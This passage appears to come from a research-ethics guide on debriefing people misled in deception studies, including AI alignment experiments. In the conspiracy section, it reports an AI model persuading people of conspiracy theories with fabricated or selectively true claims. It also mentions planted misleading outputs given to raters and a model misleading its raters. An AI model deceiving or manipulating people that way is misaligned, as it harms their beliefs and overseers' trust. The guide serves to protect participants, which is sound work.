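Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, showed this with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried an unfamiliar task and were told that they had succeeded or failed. The researchers then explained thoroughly that they had assigned the results at random beforehand, yet the false results still affected how participants saw themselves. A "process" debriefing, which also explained how such impressions persist, generally did work.

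False beliefs may survive debriefing partly because people think up reasons for them. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, and asked some of them to explain the connection in writing. People still believed in the connection after the researchers admitted that the cases were fictitious, and explaining it seemed to be part of the reason. Once people have an explanation, it can support the belief without the case studies. Instructed deceivers spend whole sessions thinking up such reasons, so they may need correcting as much as their targets do.

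Corrected news reports have a similar problem, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people read that arson had caused a fire and kept blaming arson after a correction. Corrections work better when they supply another explanation. A debate judge who hears only that the spy in "The Cool War" wasn't trying to make trouble for the United States still lacks an explanation for the arms sale. The judge can more easily reject the false motive after learning that the spy wanted scapegoats.

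### Which corrections work

Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing*, showed students a video of a man stealing a wallet, then used leading questions to suggest that his grey jacket was red and that he had stolen a camera. In a typical debriefing, the researchers told students that the study had contained misinformation. In the first experiment, with 373 people, 75% of those who had accepted that the jacket was red still did about five days later, as did 63% of those who had accepted that the thief took a camera.

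For a second experiment, with 439 people, the researchers wrote a longer debriefing that explained how memory errors arise. It identified the camera as false but didn't mention the jacket. About eight days later, 18% of those who had accepted the camera still did, compared with 65% after the typical debriefing and 76% after none. For the jacket, the figures were 74% after the longer debriefing, 78% after the typical one and 77% after none. The 18% comes from fewer than 30 people, but the difference is large. The explanation of memory errors helped only with the falsehood that the debriefing named.

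Misinformation on political subjects is harder to correct in a debriefing. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested standard debriefings on 1,827 people. Misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines made people 14.3 percentage points more hesitant about vaccination than a harmless text did. Those who read the debriefing before answering were still 8.4 points more hesitant. In a test with 1,739 other people, standard debriefings mostly worked for trivial myths, such as toilets flushing in opposite directions in each hemisphere. Success in a trivia quiz is therefore weak evidence that a debriefing would be enough for a vaccine study.

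Clayton and colleagues then showed participants a detailed fact-check immediately after measuring their beliefs, followed by a box they had to tick to confirm they had seen false information. In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this improved accuracy by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no detectable effect. Some of the gain may have come from participants repeating what they had just confirmed.

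One version also made people affirm that there is "no evidence" that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese laboratory. A participant could take this to rule out a laboratory leak of a natural virus, which is a separate question. Corrections need careful wording because an ambiguous one can leave participants with a new false belief.

### How long corrections last

Gillian Murphy, Ciara Greene and their colleagues have done some of the most useful follow-ups. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) contacted 1,547 people a week after showing them each two invented news stories about COVID-19. In the original debriefing, the researchers had repeated each story, said they had made it up, and given the facts. Over the week, the average rating of how true the stories were fell from 29 to 21 out of 100. People who had seen a story were no more likely than others to plan to act on it.

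In one story, the programmers of a contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm. Even after a second debriefing, 22% of participants said they believed the story. The researchers were reluctant to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic, so the experiment had no uncorrected group and can't show how much of the overall improvement came from the debriefing.

In *Fool Me Twice*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) retested people six months after showing them invented scandals from Ireland's abortion referendum and debriefing them. Of the 630 returning participants, 14% falsely remembered the scandal they were shown again, compared with 21% of the 474 new recruits. Debriefed people were therefore a little harder to fool than new recruits, although six months is long enough to forget a news story.

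In *Unringing the bell*, researchers tried to persuade adults that they had got lost in a shopping centre as children. After two interviews, 14% of the 123 participants said they remembered it, and another 52% believed it without remembering it. The interviewer then explained that the research team had invented the event. Belief fell to 7% immediately and was 8% three days later, among the 101 people who replied. False memories faded more slowly, to 11% immediately and 6% three days later, and most of the people who still had one no longer believed it.

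When Greene and colleagues checked belief at the follow-up, they also learned why some corrections had apparently failed. Only two people both remembered the event and believed it had happened, and they seemed to be thinking of other occasions when they may really have got lost.

### Conspiracy theories, argued and then corrected

The AI experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) are closer to alignment research. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first study, with 1,092 participants, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory.

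The misled participants then read that the AI might have used fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of the standard GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims after being given the full transcript and the instructions to mislead that the first AI had received. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second study, one person's belief that the government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10.

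It is welcome here that participants ended up believing the theories less than they did at the start, because about nine in ten of the theories were false. On an open question, the same drop could be a new mistake. The researchers took their last measurement right after the correction, so the result doesn't show how long the drop lasts.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) is encouraging on that point. Some participants had talked with a debunking AI about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Two months later, their odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden were about half the comparison group's. But the researchers hadn't planted the beliefs that the AI corrected.

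A debriefing needs evidence, even if its tone is friendly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found in *Just the Facts* that a debunking AI lost much of its effect only when they told it to persuade without facts and arguments.

Rebutting false statements is not enough, because true statements can mislead too. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. A debriefing that lists only false statements would miss the selective quotations of the New York debaters and the ambiguous icebergs at OpenAI. Debriefers also have to explain what the argument left out. In an exploratory analysis, Costello and colleagues found that belief rose in theories the AI hadn't discussed, so researchers should also ask about some related claims at follow-up.

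### What each participant needs

Targets should see every question again, with the right answer, the evidence for it, and the argument that misled them. For the quiz question about Darwin, the screen might read:

> We told your partner to argue for the *Terrier*. Darwin's ship was the *Beagle*, and its name is on the title page of his journal. Your partner made up the part about reading Darwin's letters.

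Software can fill in the assigned side and the answer, but finding the misleading argument requires reading the transcript. An AI model could do this if it has verified answers to work from and a person checks a sample. When the standard GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, 4.5% of its supporting claims were false.

Targets then rate their belief again. Anyone who still accepts the falsehood should get a chance to say why. Greene and colleagues offered "I think you're lying to me now" as one possible reason. This is a sensible option to include because people who have just learned they were misled may suspect another trick. Nobody chose it, but a link to an independent source would help anyone who does.

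The researcher should pay any compensation at this point and ask whether the target wants to withdraw their data. Fourteen people withdrew theirs across Greenspan and Loftus's two experiments. Greene and colleagues asked at the debriefing and again three days later, which helps people who need time to think. If a quiz includes forecasts, the researcher can send the target the answers once they are known.

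Deceivers should rate each answer before they learn which side they will argue, again after arguing, and once more after seeing the right answer and the evidence for it. Without the first rating, a researcher can't tell whether deceivers persuaded themselves or already held that opinion. The debriefing should explain why the study needed someone to defend a falsehood and, following Ross and colleagues, warn that people can be convinced by their own arguments.

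The debriefing should also tell deceivers that the target now has the right answer. That might have been enough for the student in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment who wanted the woman's phone number so that he could explain. It is also useful to ask deceivers, "Did you say anything you wish you hadn't?" and to give them the name of someone outside the research team to contact. Researchers shouldn't announce how many people each deceiver fooled, since some would be upset to hear it, but they can tell those who ask.

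The researcher should remove sandbaggers' deliberately low scores from any platform profile, school file or medical record, and confirm the removal to them in writing. The researcher should also show them the scores they got when they were trying, so that the fake score isn't the last feedback they get on their ability.

Annotators need a regular list, weekly for most projects, of the misleading outputs that researchers planted, with each flaw explained. If the study measures whether annotators get better at spotting such outputs without help, the list has to wait, because feedback would spoil the measurement. Annotators should know from the start when they will receive it. A developer that discovers months later that a model was misleading its raters should write to everyone who rated it, including those who have left the project.

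### When to explain, and when explaining hurts

Researchers can correct the facts before they explain the design. If participants return for several sessions, researchers can give them the correct answers after each one and explain the hypothesis at the end. A debriefing held only at the last session would miss people who drop out. Of the 4,228 people in Greene and Murphy's original study, only 1,738 completed the follow-up, so waiting until then to debrief them would have missed more than half. Waiting also doesn't reliably correct false beliefs. Without a debriefing, about three-quarters of the students who had accepted a false detail about the theft still accepted it eight days later.

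Participants may also tell future participants what to expect, especially if they are classmates or crowd workers who share a forum. This hardly matters in a debate with known rules, because the researcher can change the stories. In a study that conceals something, the researcher can run all the sessions within a few days, ask participants not to reveal the design, and tell them when they will get a full explanation. The researcher should still correct false claims about health the same day. If a same-day correction would ruin the study, the researcher should use a less dangerous falsehood.

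Debriefing could itself do harm. Repeating a false claim to correct it might make the claim more familiar and therefore more believable. Murphy and colleagues tested for this and found the opposite. But their returning participants were also less likely than new recruits to remember a true story about Pope Francis criticising the referendum result (15% compared with 25%). Another true story showed no such difference, so this is only a hint that debriefing can make people too suspicious. It takes little effort to tell participants which of the things they heard were true.

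Learning the right answer doesn't necessarily restore a participant's mood. In *Debriefed but still troubled*, Miketta and Friese (2019) examined whether debriefing undoes the harm when researchers have deliberately threatened people's self-image. Greenspan and Loftus report that more extensive, personalised debriefings like the one they used tend to remove the effects of false feedback better than standard ones. They told people that memory errors are normal, and a similar sentence could spare a target some embarrassment. Participants who seem fine when they leave may still feel bad that evening, so researchers should give them a contact who will answer.

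### A timetable, and when to stop

Someone who didn't run the session should send the follow-ups, as in *Unringing the bell*, so that participants feel less pressure to be polite.

| When | Targets | Deceivers | Sandbaggers | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of session | Corrections, new belief ratings, money owed, offer to withdraw data | Right answers and evidence, new belief ratings, question about regret | Honest score, written confirmation that the low one is gone | List of planted outputs, or the date when it will come |
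| One week | Same claims and a few related ones, second offer to withdraw data | Belief, mood and regret | Check that no record or platform rating has suffered | Next list, and a check of which false claims they still believe |
| Three months | Same questions again if the subject was health, money or politics | Same questions again for anyone who deceived for weeks or months | Second check if a record needed correcting | Test with new honest and misleading outputs |

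The three-month follow-up date is a compromise. By six months, people may already have acted on the false belief, and if they have since forgotten it, the follow-up may not show that the correction failed.

A researcher should stop recruiting if, even after the correction, misled participants believe a falsehood more often than they would have without the study. In Greene and Murphy's design, each participant sees a random half of the false claims in the first session, and the follow-up asks about all of them. The unseen claims provide a baseline, so no one has to be left uncorrected for comparison.

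In a hypothetical study, persuaders defend a false claim about vaccines to 200 people, while another 200 discuss something else. A week later, 24 of the misled people believe the claim, compared with 10 of the others. The gap is 7 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 12, so around 14 people probably believe the claim because of the study. The researcher should stop the study, send all the misled participants a better correction, inform the ethics committee, and restart only after a small trial shows that the new correction eliminates the gap.

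If the numbers were 18 and 10, the gap would be 4 points (with a range of about −1 to 9), which is not statistically significant. A quiz about Darwin could reasonably continue after that result, but the vaccine study should still pause, because the correction could have left as many as nine people in every hundred misinformed.

Researchers should pause a study the same day if, for example, even one participant has put off a vaccination because of something a persuader said, or one debater is in serious distress about what they did. They should do this whatever the average results show, and find out whether it could happen to anyone else.
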